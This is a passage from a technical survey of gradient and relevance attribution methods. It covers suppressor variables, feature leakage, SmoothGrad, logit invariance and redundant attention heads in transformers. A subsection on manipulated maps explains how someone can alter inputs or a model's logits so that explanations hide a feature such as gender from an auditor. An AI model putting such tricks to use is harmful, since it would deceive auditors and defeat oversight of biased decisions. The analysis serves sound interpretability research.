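Wilming and colleagues showed mathematically that, in their two-class problem, the gradient, LRP, Integrated Gradients, LIME (which fits a simple model around one example) and the usual form of SHAP all give x₂ a nonzero score. So do counterfactual explanations, which look for the smallest input change that would alter the decision. An earlier benchmark from the same group, *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), found that many popular methods performed poorly on this kind of data.

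The methods that score x₂ at zero all use the correlations in the training data, as activation patterns do. One of them averages the model's output over the examples that share a given value of x₂, and this average is the same for every value. A variant of SHAP also uses the correlations, replacing missing inputs with values that are likely given the known ones. But it gives x₂ a nonzero score, because knowing x₂ improves the prediction once x₁ is known.

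The feature x₂ also appears important in removal tests, because setting it to zero changes the output of x₁ − x₂ from z to z + d and makes the predictions worse. Haufe and colleagues object to using such tests as proof that an attribution is correct, since methods score better on them for marking suppressors such as x₂ as important.

They propose a minimum requirement, the statistical association property: a method should give a feature nonzero importance only if the feature is statistically associated with the target. They argue that attributions from methods without this property can't reliably support the conclusions people want to draw. A scientist might mistake age for a risk factor for the disease. An auditor who sees a high score for gender in a hiring model might conclude that the model discriminates, when it may be using gender to remove a gender-related distortion from another input.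 Following a recommendation to change x₂ could alter the model's output without altering the outcome the model predicts.

One could reply that the model does use x₂. If the instrument that records x₂ failed, the predictions would get worse, and a score of zero would have hidden this dependence. On this view, the gradient of (1, −1) is correct, and a faithful attribution must mark x₂. Haufe and colleagues partly agree, noting that a developer who wants to remove unused inputs needs to know every feature the model uses, and that most attribution methods aim to find those features.

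The disagreement is largely about which change is meant. Suppose z = 1 and the disturbance rises from 5 to 6. Both inputs rise with it, from (6, 5) to (7, 6), and the output stays at 1. If only the recorded value of x₂ rises to 6, the output falls to 0. The gradient describes this isolated change, while someone asking whether the disturbance influences predictions is asking about the joint change.

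The reply seems right about the gradient's accuracy, but it doesn't justify the inferences that Haufe and colleagues criticise. A protected attribute can have a large gradient whether the model exploits it or corrects for it, and only information about the data can distinguish the two cases. Haufe and colleagues' own requirement is also weak, because a method that gave every input a score of zero would satisfy it. They acknowledge that it is necessary but not sufficient.

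The formal results concern linear models. Wilming and colleagues also don't expect real suppressors to be perfectly independent of the target. In the 2026 version of their paper, Haufe and colleagues report that PatternGAM and PatternLocal, which extend activation patterns to nonlinear models, have outperformed earlier methods in benchmarks with nonlinear data.

### Do large gradients mark informative pixels?

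*Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* tested how gradients relate to informative pixels in ordinary image datasets. Its measure, DiffROAR, extends an earlier remove-and-retrain test by comparing both ends of a ranking. It takes four steps:

1. Train a network and rank the pixels of every image by the magnitude of their gradients.
2. Make one copy of the dataset that keeps only the top k% of pixels in each image, and another that keeps only the bottom k%, with all other pixels set to zero.
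3. Train a new network of the same type on each copy.
4. Subtract the test accuracy for the bottom pixels from the accuracy for the top pixels.

A positive score means pixels with large gradients are more informative than pixels with small ones. A random ranking scores zero on average. The experiments averaged results over five runs and varied k from 5% to 100%.

| Dataset | Network | Score after standard training |
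|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | Fully connected, two hidden layers | Positive at every level below 100% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | Fully connected, two hidden layers | About the same as a random ranking at most levels |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | ResNet-50 | Negative when less than 40% of pixels remain |
| ImageNet-10 (photographs in ten broad classes) | ResNet-18 | Negative when less than 40% of pixels remain |

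In the two ResNets, the pixels with the largest gradients were less useful for recognising the image than those with the smallest. Changing the learning rate and other retraining settings didn't alter this result. Three other convolutional networks scored about −5, 1 and 2 percentage points with 20% of the pixels, so gradients can rank pixels poorly in other networks too, though clearly negative scores may be less widespread.

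Discarding signs may cause part of the problem. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, ranking pixels by the derivative times the sign of the input did better than ranking by magnitude when fewer than half of the pixels remained.

A DiffROAR score can be negative even when the gradient describes the network correctly. Suppose again that x₁ = z + 2d, x₂ = d and f = x₁ − 2x₂. Ranking by gradient magnitude puts the suppressor, x₂, first. A new model trained on x₂ alone can only guess, while one trained on x₁ alone does better, so the score is negative although the gradient is exactly right about f. The experiments don't show whether suppressors caused the ResNets' negative scores, and DiffROAR can't rule this out because it measures how informative pixels are.

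The paper names two limits. The method assumes that the retrained networks learn the same features as the original one. Skipping the retraining would avoid this assumption, but the results were then inconsistent between types of network, possibly because the masked images differ so much from the training images. The method also fails on fully redundant data. If every pixel is positive in one class and negative in the other, any selection of pixels is equally informative, so every ranking scores zero.

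### Gradients in the empty block

Nobody knows which pixels a network uses in real photographs, so the paper also introduced BlockMNIST, the dataset of digits and null blocks described earlier. The gradients of standard networks highlighted both blocks when the digit could be in either half of the image, but only the digit when the digit was always at the top.

The null block contains a square pattern that is the same for both classes. The networks reached 99.99% accuracy, and setting all the pixels in this block to zero rarely changed their predictions. The paper calls the marks on the null block "feature leakage" because the map for one image also shows where the evidence lies in other images.

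A network trained with the digit always at the top was only about 55% accurate when the digit moved to the bottom. It had apparently learned to detect digits only at the top, which would explain why its gradients did not highlight the null block. The main experiments used the digits 0 and 1, but the leakage also appeared with other pairs and with all ten digits.

Multiplying by the input or averaging gradients did not prevent methods from marking the null block. In the standard networks trained on BlockMNIST, LRP, Integrated Gradients, guided backpropagation and two other methods all marked it. For some images, LRP marked only the null block in ResNet-18. Unlike the other methods, LRP also still marked the null block when the digit was always at the top.

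A theorem in the paper shows that training itself can cause leakage. The theorem uses a simplified dataset in which each image consists of d blocks. One of the first d/2 blocks, chosen at random, contains the signal, a fixed vector multiplied by 1 or −1 depending on the class. The signal never appears in the second half, and all the blocks contain a little noise. The network is infinitely wide and has one hidden layer of ReLUs. Earlier work had shown that if gradient descent converges in this setting, it reaches a max-margin classifier. Such a classifier puts its worst score on the training distribution as far on the correct side as possible for weights of a fixed total size.

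The theorem states that some max-margin classifier has a gradient of equal size in each of the first d/2 blocks and zero in all the others. This gradient thus shows which positions can contain a signal, but not where the signal is in the given image.

The reason is easiest to see with ten blocks of one number each and no noise. Each image then has a 1 or −1 in one of the first five positions and zeros elsewhere. The classifier in the proof effectively adds up the values in those five positions and classifies the image by the sign of the sum. One pair of hidden units can do this for every image, which uses the available weight more efficiently than a separate detector for each position. But the derivative of a sum is the same for all its terms, so the gradient is equal at all five positions even though only one is nonzero. Standard training produced this pattern in an experiment with 10,000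 hidden units.

The theorem guarantees only that such a classifier exists, not that every max-margin classifier leaks. It also doesn't imply that gradient times input would fail on the simplified data. Without noise, every position except the signal is zero, so the product would highlight only the signal. In BlockMNIST, the null block contains nonzero pixels, so multiplying by the input can't remove the leakage there.

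### Why robust training improves the maps

Adversarial training makes a network resistant to small, deliberately chosen changes to its inputs. Each training step searches for the change, within a fixed budget, that most increases the network's error, then trains the network on the altered image. In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, networks trained this way had positive DiffROAR scores on all four datasets, and the scores rose with the budget. With 10% of the pixels on SVHN, their scores were roughly 10 to 30 percentage points higher than those of standard networks. On BlockMNIST, their gradients highlighted the digit but not the null block.

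The example with five positions suggests why. Take the image (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) and let an adversary change every position by up to 0.35. The classifier that adds up the positions could then output 0.65 − 4 × 0.35 = −0.75 and choose the wrong class. A more robust classifier can use a separate pair of units for each position, ReLU(x − 0.4) − ReLU(−x − 0.4), and add up the results. The adversary can't push any of the empty positions past 0.4, and the first position still contributes 0.25. For the unaltered image, only the first position's pair has a nonzero derivative, so the gradient marks only that position, which is the correct one.

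In the paper's experiments, the gradients of networks adversarially trained on this dataset with a budget of 0.35 did mark only the signal. The proof for this case depends on a conjecture about which classifier adversarial training finds, and the paper does not explain how the training prevents leakage in larger networks.

Srinivas and colleagues offer a more general account. They model real images as lying on a curved surface, the data manifold, which occupies only a small part of the space of possible pixel values. A small change can move an image along the manifold, towards another realistic image, or off it, towards something unlike any real image. They prove that for very small random changes, a model is less sensitive to off-manifold changes to exactly the extent that its gradient lies along the manifold.

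In the example with duplicated inputs, the data lie on the line x₁ = x₂, so the direction (1, 1) is along the manifold and (1, −1) is off it. The gradient (3, −2) equals 0.5 × (1, 1) + 2.5 × (1, −1), so 96% of its squared length is off the manifold. This share is 50% for the gradient (1, 0) and zero for (0.5, 0.5).

Robust training penalises sensitivity in every direction. Separating the classes requires some sensitivity along the manifold, so reducing it there makes classification worse. Training can reduce sensitivity off the manifold without this harm, because the training examples don't vary in that direction. Srinivas and colleagues present this as an argument, not a proof, and support it mainly with experiments.

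Srinivas and colleagues trained ResNet-18 classifiers on CIFAR-10 with several kinds of robust training and used an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images, to estimate the manifold. More robustness at first reduced only sensitivity off the manifold. Beyond a certain level, it also reduced sensitivity along the manifold, and accuracy fell steeply. The gradients looked most like images at an intermediate level of robustness. The researchers measured this by comparing the gradients with the output of an image generator that indicates how to make a picture more typical of its class. This comparison measures visual resemblance, so it can't by itself establish that the maps are faithful.

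An ideal classifier can rely on an input that is independent of the class, which makes another part of their account doubtful. They divide each image into a signal and a distractor that is independent of the class, and argue that the gradient of an ideal classifier is zero on the distractor. For linear models, they reason that any input uncorrelated with the target should get a weight of zero. Suppressors are counterexamples. In the problem that Wilming and colleagues analysed, x₂ is independent of the class, but the best possible classifier gives it a substantial weight. The argument also has to assume that the distractor doesn't help to remove noise from the signal.

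Robust training can reduce the weight of a suppressor, but only by letting more noise into the output. Suppose a model predicts z from x₁ = z + d and x₂ = d, where z and d both have variance 1. Adding a penalty equal to the sum of the squared weights changes the best weights from (1, −1) to (0.4, −0.2). The suppressor's gradient was as large as that of x₁ and is now half as large. But the model no longer cancels the disturbance completely, and its average squared error rises from 0 to 0.4.

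Robust training can give clearer maps, but they explain the robust network, not a standard network already in use, which may rely on different features. Replacing the standard network with a robust one to get better maps can also reduce accuracy. In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, the adversarially trained networks were less accurate on unaltered images than the standard ones.

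## Noise and arbitrariness in raw gradient maps

Raw gradient maps of photographs usually look speckled, with bright pixels scattered over the background as well as the object. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) considered two explanations in *SmoothGrad*. The network may really depend on those scattered pixels, or its derivatives may fluctuate so quickly as the input changes that their values at any one image mean little.

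They favoured the second explanation and illustrated it with the image classifier Inception v3. They added faint random noise to a photograph, moved from the original to the noisy version in small steps, and plotted the derivatives for one pixel at each step. A person couldn't tell the first image from the last, and the network classified every image along the way correctly. But the pixel's derivatives changed considerably, even relative to the largest derivative in the map.

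### Why the gradient jumps between similar inputs

A small change to the input can switch some ReLUs on or off. How much this changes the gradient depends on the paths through the network. A path runs from an input through one neuron in each layer to the output. It adds the product of its weights to the gradient only if all its neurons are on.

*The Shattered Gradients Problem* (Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues, 2017) calculates how similar the gradients at two inputs are in a network with random weights. It assumes that each input activates half the neurons in a layer, and that a quarter of the neurons are active for both inputs. A path through the network that is active for the first input therefore has a 1/2 chance at each layer of staying active for the second. After L layers the correlation between the gradients is 1/2ᴸ, or about 0.001 for ten layers.

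A skip connection adds a layer's input to its output, which creates a path around the layer. This path is open for every input, while two inputs share half of the paths through the layer's neurons. Both kinds of path contribute equally, so the correlation between the gradients at two inputs falls to 3/4 of its value with each layer, instead of 1/2 without skip connections.

That is still exponential decay. The large improvement comes from combining skip connections with batch normalisation, which rescales each neuron's values across a batch of examples. Multiplying each layer's contribution by a small factor β before adding it to the bypass can help further.

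| Network with random weights | Correlation after L layers | At 100 layers |
|---|---|---|
| No skip connections | 1/2ᴸ | Practically 0 |
| Skip connections only | (3/4)ᴸ | Practically 0 |
| Skip connections and batch normalisation, β = 1 | Falls roughly as 1/√L | 0.1 |
| The same with β = 0.1 | Falls roughly as 1/√L | 0.7 |

Balduzzi and colleagues also plotted the gradients of networks with a single input and 200 ReLUs per layer, at 256 evenly spaced input values. With one hidden layer, the gradient drifted like a random walk, because raising the input switches neurons on or off one at a time. With 24 layers, it looked like white noise, in which neighbouring values are unrelated. The gradient of a 50-layer network with skip connections fell in between. Convolutional networks for small photographs (CIFAR-10) behaved similarly. At 50 layers, the gradients for different images had visible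 structure only in networks with skip connections.

These results are about untrained networks, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect training to reduce the problem. The 1/2ᴸ correlation also applies to typical pairs of inputs, not to two nearly identical photographs. If 99% of the neurons that are on in each layer stay on for the second image, the same calculation gives a correlation of 0.99⁵⁰, or 0.61, after 50 layers. If 90% stay on, the correlation is 0.005. So in a deep network, modest switching can produce a nearly uncorrelated map, but the theory doesn't predict how much switching happens in a trained classifier.

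This noise doesn't require entanglement, since it also appears in random networks, which have learned no concepts. It doesn't require redundancy either, and redundancy among neurons should reduce it. In networks without batch normalisation, more neurons were active for both of two inputs in deeper layers, which Balduzzi and colleagues interpreted as increasing redundancy. In their model, two inputs have more similar gradients when they activate more of the same neurons.

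In ReLU networks, relevance maps from the basic rule equal gradient times input, so they fluctuate as the gradient does. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that the same is true of DeepLIFT if the network has no biases and the baseline is zero.

### Grid patterns from downsampling

Image classifiers shrink the image as it passes through the layers, and this leaves a regular pattern in the gradient. One way to shrink it is a strided convolution, which moves its filter two pixels at a time instead of one. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues, 2024) gives a minimal example with a 2 × 2 filter whose weights are 1, 1, 1 and −1. If the output is the sum of all the filter's responses, the gradient is 1 at three pixels of every 2 × 2 block and −1 at the fourth, regardless of the image.

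The pattern appears even if all the weights are equal. A 3 × 3 filter with a stride of two covers some pixels four times, some twice and some once, so if every weight is 1, the derivatives alternate between 4, 2 and 1. The z-plus relevance rule has the same problem. On a uniform image, it would divide the relevance of each filter position equally among nine pixels, so the pixels' totals would again be in the ratio 4 : 2 : 1.

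Max-pooling, another way to shrink an image, keeps only the largest value in each small window. In the backward pass, the unit with that value gets the whole derivative and the others in the window get zero. Average pooling over a window of four units would give each unit a quarter of the derivative.

In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023) measured such patterns by spatial frequency, which is high when values alternate from pixel to pixel. In a ResNet50, the high-frequency part of the gradient jumped at each max-pooling step. This also happened in an untrained network, and replacing max-pooling with average pooling largely prevented it. The jump therefore comes from the architecture and doesn't require entangled concepts or redundant evidence.

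Their remedy, FORGrad, filters high frequencies out of the gradient before computing the map. They chose the cut-off for each network and attribution method using 1,280 ImageNet images and tested it on others. To score a map, they take the average class probability while inserting pixels in order of importance and subtract the average while deleting them in the same order, so higher is better.

| Method on ResNet50 | Unfiltered | Filtered |
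|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| Gradient times input | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.31 | 0.35 |

RISE, which masks random parts of the image and uses no gradients, scored 0.41. But it took 626 seconds for 100 images, while the filtered gradient took 0.89 seconds.

The gains are large but somewhat overstated, because the cut-off was tuned to the same score. A second measure, which compares the maps with the effects of removing random sets of pixels, hardly changed (for the gradient, it was 0.40 before filtering and 0.39 after). Muzellec and colleagues attribute this to the measure's bias towards high frequencies. Unfiltered guided backpropagation also beats the filtered gradient in the table, which is worrying because its maps depend so little on the class. Filtering had a weaker effect in a vision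 transformer.

Muzellec and colleagues call the high frequencies noise, partly because the filtered gradient predicted changes in the output almost as well as the original. I think "noise" is the wrong word for the grid. In the 2 × 2 example, replacing the four derivatives with their average gives 0.5 for each pixel. Raising all four pixels by 0.1 raises the output by 0.2, as both the original and averaged gradients predict. Raising only the fourth pixel by 0.1 lowers the output by 0.1, but the averaged gradient predicts a rise of 0.05. Filtering therefore makes the map easier to read as a description of patches, but loses the correct derivatives for single pixels.

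Experiments by Herdt and colleagues support this reading. They removed the grid from maps of hidden layers, where it is strongest, in three ways. One shifts the gradient by one pixel in each direction and averages the copies. Another does the same in the forward pass, which changes the network's predictions. The third trains smoother replacements for the strided layers. All three reduced the differences between neighbouring pixels in gradient maps, by 12.6–21.8% on average. But in deletion tests with DeepLIFT on ImageNet classifiers, scores got worse by 12% with the trained replacements, 16% with the shifted gradients and 44% with the altered forward pass. They suggest that the original network may really rely more on some pixels than on their neighbours because of the stride.

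### Averaging over noisy copies

SmoothGrad, the method of Smilkov and colleagues, averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image:

SG(x) = (1/n) Σₖ ∇f(x + εₖ),

where each εₖ is random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. They recommend a σ of 10–20% of the range of pixel values, and saw little change in the maps beyond 50 copies. They judged the maps by eye, on 200 images, and found them more coherent than plain gradients or Integrated Gradients.

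Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2024) show in *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* that, as n grows, SmoothGrad's average converges to the gradient of a smoothed network whose output at x is the average of f over noisy versions of x. SmoothGrad therefore measures how the average output over noisy pictures would change as x changes, rather than recovering a cleaner version of the original gradient.

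Smoothing a ReLU's gradient removes the jump at zero, but it also largely hides which side of zero the input is on. The raw derivative jumps from 0 at x = −0.01 to 1 at x = 0.01. Averaged over Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1, the derivative rises only from 0.46 to 0.54 between the same two points.

Averaging doesn't remove errors of interpretation that are the same in every noisy copy. For the suppressor model f = x₁ − x₂, every copy and the average have the gradient (1, −1). Averaging usually doesn't remove saturation from redundant evidence either. For min(1, x₁ + x₂) at (1, 1), noise with σ = 0.2 gives each input an average derivative of only 0.0002, because the sum almost never falls below 1. Even with σ = 1, which is as large as the inputs, the average derivative rises only to 0.24.

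In Muzellec and colleagues' ResNet50 tests, SmoothGrad maps were much more stable than gradient maps. When the researchers added noise to the image, the distance between the original and new maps was 0.22 for SmoothGrad and 0.67 for the gradient. The insertion and deletion score changed much less, from 0.18 for the gradient to 0.23 for SmoothGrad. SmoothGrad's averaging is designed to make maps stable, so this score is better evidence about faithfulness than the stability result.

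The noisy copies also create new problems. A white pixel already has the maximum value, so half of its noisy values are impossible in a real image. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes part of the remaining noise in SmoothGrad maps to such values and estimates their share at up to 12.6%. The variant NoiseGrad perturbs the weights instead of the image, so its map averages over many slightly different networks, only one of which made the prediction.

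### The same probabilities with different gradients

Smoothing can't help if the function being differentiated is itself partly arbitrary. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that this is true of logits. Adding the same function g(x) to every logit sᵢ leaves all the probabilities unchanged, because the extra factor cancels in the softmax:

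e^(sᵢ + g) / Σⱼ e^(sⱼ + g) = e^(sᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(sⱼ).

Adding the same function g(x) to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged but changes the gradient of each logit by ∇g. For example, suppose a classifier has the logits 2x₁ for "cat" and x₂ for "dog". Adding 5x₃ to both changes the gradient of the cat logit from (2, 0, 0) to (2, 0, 5). The map then marks x₃ as the most important input, although x₃ has no effect on any probability.

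Relevance maps are equally exposed, since they divide up the same logit. Under the basic rule, x₃ would receive a relevance of 5x₃.

Two other targets avoid the problem. In the difference between the two logits, g cancels, so the gradient is (2, −1, 0) with or without it. The gradient of a probability is also unaffected, because ∇g cancels in the formula from the first section, but it nearly vanishes for very confident predictions. The gradient of the logit difference need not vanish there, but using it requires choosing a class for comparison, and "why cat and not dog?" can have a different answer from "why cat and not lorry?"

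This freedom is a kind of redundancy in how the output is described, because many sets of logits produce the same probabilities. It doesn't require shared neurons or redundant evidence in the input.

Logit gradients often highlight the object, which is puzzling if they can be arbitrary. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that a classifier's logits also implicitly model what images in each class look like. If e^(sᵢ) is proportional to the probability of an image within class i, then the logit gradient shows how to make the image more typical of that class. Adding g changes how typical the image seems but not how the classes compare.

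To test this, they trained versions of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. Score-matching pushes the implicit image model towards the real data, and anti-score-matching pushes it away. A fourth network was trained with a penalty on large gradients. They then generated images by increasing a logit and checked how often a separate classifier recognised the intended class.

| Training | Accuracy on real images | Generated images recognised |
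|---|---|---|
| Standard | 78.01% | 59.47% |
| Score-matching | 72.20% | 72.75% |
| Anti-score-matching | 74.87% | 16.40% |
| Gradient penalty | 76.60% | 80.07% |

They also replaced the pixels with the smallest gradients by the image's mean and measured how well the networks kept their accuracy. The networks trained with score-matching and the gradient penalty did best, and the anti-score-matched network did worst. So networks with similar accuracy can have gradient maps of very different quality, which fits the hypothesis. The gradient penalty's success complicates the hypothesis, since the penalty doesn't explicitly train an image model.

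When Srinivas and Fleuret used each network's gradients to choose pixels for the standard network, the gradients of the score-matched and penalised networks worked better than the standard network's own. This casts more doubt on the test than on the maps, because a map can apparently do well by marking pixels that matter in images generally, without describing the network under study.

They advise against using logit gradients for interpretation, and recommend measuring changes in probability or accuracy in pixel-removal tests, because a change in the logit includes any change in g. This caution applies to the tests by Chormai and colleagues and by Heydari and colleagues in earlier sections, which measured logits.

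### Manipulated maps

Someone who wants to mislead an auditor can exploit these weaknesses by changing the input or the model. Srinivas and Fleuret cite several studies of input changes, including Ghorbani, Abid and Zou's *Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile* (2019), as showing that nearly identical images can have arbitrarily different explanations. In their 2026 survey, Sarpong and Commey consider it well documented that manipulation can produce arbitrary attribution maps while barely changing the prediction.

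Suppose a network computes max(x₁, x₂) as ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂). An attacker can change the input from (1, 0.99) to (0.99, 1) while the output stays at exactly 1.

| Method | Scores at (1, 0.99) | Scores at (0.99, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 |
| Basic relevance rule | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 |
| SmoothGrad, σ = 0.1 | 0.53 and 0.47 | 0.47 and 0.53 |
| Z-plus rule | 0.01 and 0.99 | 0 and 1 |

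Changing each input by 0.01 reverses both the gradient map and the basic relevance map. Entanglement plays no part here, but redundancy does, because the output can stay the same only if the second input can replace the first.

The z-plus map barely moves. The z-plus rule assigns each unit relevance in proportion to its activation, and a ReLU's activation is zero when it switches, so the map has no sudden jumps. It can still change steeply, which may be enough for an attacker. The map is also a poor one here, since it assigns x₁ almost no relevance at (1, 0.99), where the output equals x₁.

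Srinivas and Fleuret credit Heo, Joo and Moon (2019) with showing experimentally that an attacker can alter a network to produce arbitrary explanations without affecting its performance. They offer a mathematical reason, which is that adding the same function of the input to every logit changes the logits' gradients but not the predicted probabilities. For example, a lender's model has the logits 2 × income + 3 × gender for "approve" and 0 for "reject". Subtracting 3 × gender from both leaves every decision and probability unchanged, but the approval logit becomes 2 × income, so its derivative with respect to gender falls from 3 to 0.

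Relevance scores are misleading too, because no rule can assign gender a share of a logit that no longer depends on it. An auditor can uncover the trick by explaining the difference between the two logits, which is still 2 × income + 3 × gender.

The gradients of logit differences and losses can also be manipulated. Srinivas and Fleuret add a tiny, rapid wave, ε sin(mx), to the loss. Adding the same wave to the logit difference in a two-class model with ε = 0.001 and m = 1,000 changes the probability by at most 0.00025, but can change the logit difference's derivative by as much as 1. SmoothGrad with σ = 0.1 would remove practically all of the wave's effect on the gradient. It would not undo the lender's trick, because the altered gradient is the same at every noisy copy of the input. Neither trick depends on entangled concepts or redundant evidence.

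## Redundant attention heads and layers in transformers

In the earlier examples, two inputs carried the same evidence. Components inside a network can also be redundant, and researchers have studied this most closely in the attention heads of language models.

A transformer represents each token (a word or part of a word) by a vector, and every layer adds its output to that vector. An attention layer contains several attention heads, which copy information between positions in the text. At each position, a head computes a query and compares it with the keys of that position and all earlier ones. A softmax turns the resulting attention scores into weights, and the head outputs the weighted sum of the positions' value vectors. MLP layers, which sit between the attention layers, are ordinary layers of neurons that process each position separately.

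Many attention heads seem dispensable when removed one at a time. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes a six-layer model with 48 heads, where removing a single head substantially reduced translation quality in only 17 cases. Single-head removal can't show whether the other 31 heads do nothing useful or whether other heads can replace them.

### Patching a component

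Activation patching runs a model on one prompt but replaces the activation of a single component with the activation it had on another prompt. The effect of component n is

c(n) = L(x, with n set to n(x′)) − L(x),

where x is the original prompt, x′ is the other prompt, n(x′) is the component's activation on it, and L is a measure of the output, such as the difference between two logits.

This takes a separate run of the model for every component. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, counted 2.7 billion neuron activations for a prompt of 1,024 tokens in Chinchilla 70B, a language model with 70 billion parameters. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from a gradient:

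ĉ(n) = (n(x′) − n(x)) · ∂L/∂n,

with the gradient evaluated on the original prompt. It needs two forward passes and one backward pass. Apart from the sign, this is gradient times input with the other prompt's activation as the baseline, so it has the same trouble with functions that bend between the two activations.

### Heads that replace other heads

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) traces how GPT-2 small completes sentences that name two people and then repeat one of the names. For example, the right continuation of "Mary and John arrived, and John handed the keys to" is "Mary". The model preferred the right name in 99.3% of cases. The paper's explanation involves 26 of the model's 144 heads, including three "name mover" heads that attend to "Mary" and copy the name to the output.

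When Wang and colleagues knocked out the name mover heads, other heads that normally don't copy the name began to do so. The researchers called these backup name mover heads. They also found two heads that do the opposite of the name movers and lower the logit of the correct name.

A backup head can make activation patching and attribution patching disagree. Suppose a name mover head adds a to the logit and a backup head adds ReLU(1 − a). At a = 1.2, the backup is off and the logit is 1.2. Setting a to zero turns the backup on, so the logit falls only to 1, and activation patching would measure a drop of 0.2. The derivative at a = 1.2 is 1, so attribution patching predicts a drop of 1.2, six times the actual drop. The logit would fall by 1.2 if both heads were removed. Neither method detects the backup head in the intact model, because that head contributes nothing there.

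In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar behaviour in whole layers of Chinchilla 7B. They measured each layer's importance on factual prompts in two ways. The direct effect is what the layer's output itself adds to the logit of the most likely token. The total effect is how much that logit changes when they replace the layer's output with its output on other prompts and let the later layers respond. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because replacing the output also disturbs the later layers that depend on it.

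In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more, which partly compensated for the loss. McGrath and colleagues had trained the model without dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and might otherwise explain why a network learns backups.

They also saw late MLP layers that lower the logit of the likeliest token. When an earlier attention layer stopped raising that logit, these MLP layers lowered it less, so some of the apparent repair is a weakening of this opposing effect. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports both mechanisms in the language model Pythia-410M. Removing ten retrieval heads one at a time increased the contribution of backup heads and almost eliminated the effect of the heads that suppress copying.

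*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) disputes the idea of self-repair, arguing that later layers already counteract a component's effect in the intact model. This affects whether a gradient includes the compensation. If a later layer always subtracts 0.9*a* from the logit, where *a* is the component's output, the derivative with respect to *a* includes that response. But if a backup head is off until *a* falls below 1, the derivative at *a* = 1.2 can't include its effect.

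Normalisation layers also compensate for missing components. Edin and colleagues, whose work is discussed below, credit *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) with identifying this effect. Suppose two heads each add 1.5 to the first coordinate of a vector, which is then (3, 4). Dividing by its length of 5 gives a first coordinate of 0.6. Without one head, the vector is (1.5, 4), its length is 4.27 and the normalised coordinate is 0.35. The coordinate therefore falls by 0.25, whereas it would fall by 0.3 if the divisor stayed at 5. The gradient at the original vector gives an estimate of only 0.19.

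### Saturated attention and cancelling effects

Kramár and colleagues looked for components that activation patching ranks as important but attribution patching misses. They identified two causes.

Gradients can underestimate the effect of a change when attention is saturated. Suppose a head's attention scores for two positions are 5 and 0, so the first position gets a weight of 0.993. If another prompt lowers the first score to 0, the weight falls to 0.5, a change of −0.49. But the softmax has a slope of only 0.0066 at the starting point, so the gradient estimate of the change is −0.03.

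Their correction recomputes the softmax with the patched query or key and multiplies the actual change in the attention weights by the gradient with respect to those weights. In this example, the weight change is exact, so the linear approximation applies only to the rest of the network. Correcting all queries and keys takes less compute than two additional forward passes.

The other cause is cancellation between direct and indirect effects. Suppose a component directly raises the logit by 10 and indirectly lowers it by 9 through later layers, for a total of 1. If the gradient overestimates the indirect effect by 10%, the total becomes 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, and the component looks ten times less important than it is.

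To prevent this, Kramár and colleagues repeat the backward pass once for every layer, each time setting the gradient through that layer to zero, and average the absolute values of the resulting scores. If the −9 passes through one layer, blocking that layer leaves the 10. In Pythia-12B, two of the three neurons with the worst misses that this step corrected had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as their total effects, which fits the explanation. The third neuron had no direct effect, so its error must have had a different cause.

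The combined method, AtP\*, missed fewer important components than plain attribution patching. For attention heads, most of the improvement came from recomputing the softmax. Blocking layers helped less when results were averaged over many prompts, because the cancellation tends to depend on the prompt.

AtP\* doesn't solve the problem of backup heads, because Kramár and colleagues judge it by how well it predicts the results of activation patching on one component at a time. In the small model above, AtP\* would give the name mover a score of 0.2 if it matched those results perfectly. They acknowledge that this ground truth can give too little weight to components when later ones compensate for them.

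### GIM and joint effects

*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) introduces Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), a method that estimates the effect of changing several interacting components together.

Redundancy can occur inside a single attention head. Suppose three positions have attention weights of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02 and values of 1, 1 and 0, so the head outputs 0.98. Masking the first position moves almost all its weight to the second, which has the same value, so the output falls only to 0.96. Masking both positions reduces the output to 0.

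The gradient disappears for the same reason. If sⱼ is the weight of position j, aⱼ its attention score and gⱼ the derivative of the output with respect to sⱼ, then

∂z/∂aⱼ = sⱼ Σₖ sₖ(gⱼ − gₖ),

where z is the output. Positions with equal derivatives cancel in the sum. In the example, the first position's score has a gradient of 0.49 × 0.02 = 0.0098, although the derivative with respect to its weight is 1. No single weight is close to 1, so this isn't the saturation that Kramár and colleagues describe.

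GIM makes three changes to the backward pass and leaves the forward pass alone:

1. It recomputes the softmax at a higher temperature, which means dividing the scores by a constant, here 2. The weights become 0.454, 0.454 and 0.092, and the product above rises from 0.0098 to 0.042. (If the derivative also keeps the factor of ½ that comes with the temperature, the result is 0.021.)
2. It treats the divisor in normalisation layers as a constant, so the other components no longer seem to make up for a missing one.
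3. It halves the gradient wherever the network multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input, such as a query and a key, because gradient times input would count that input twice.

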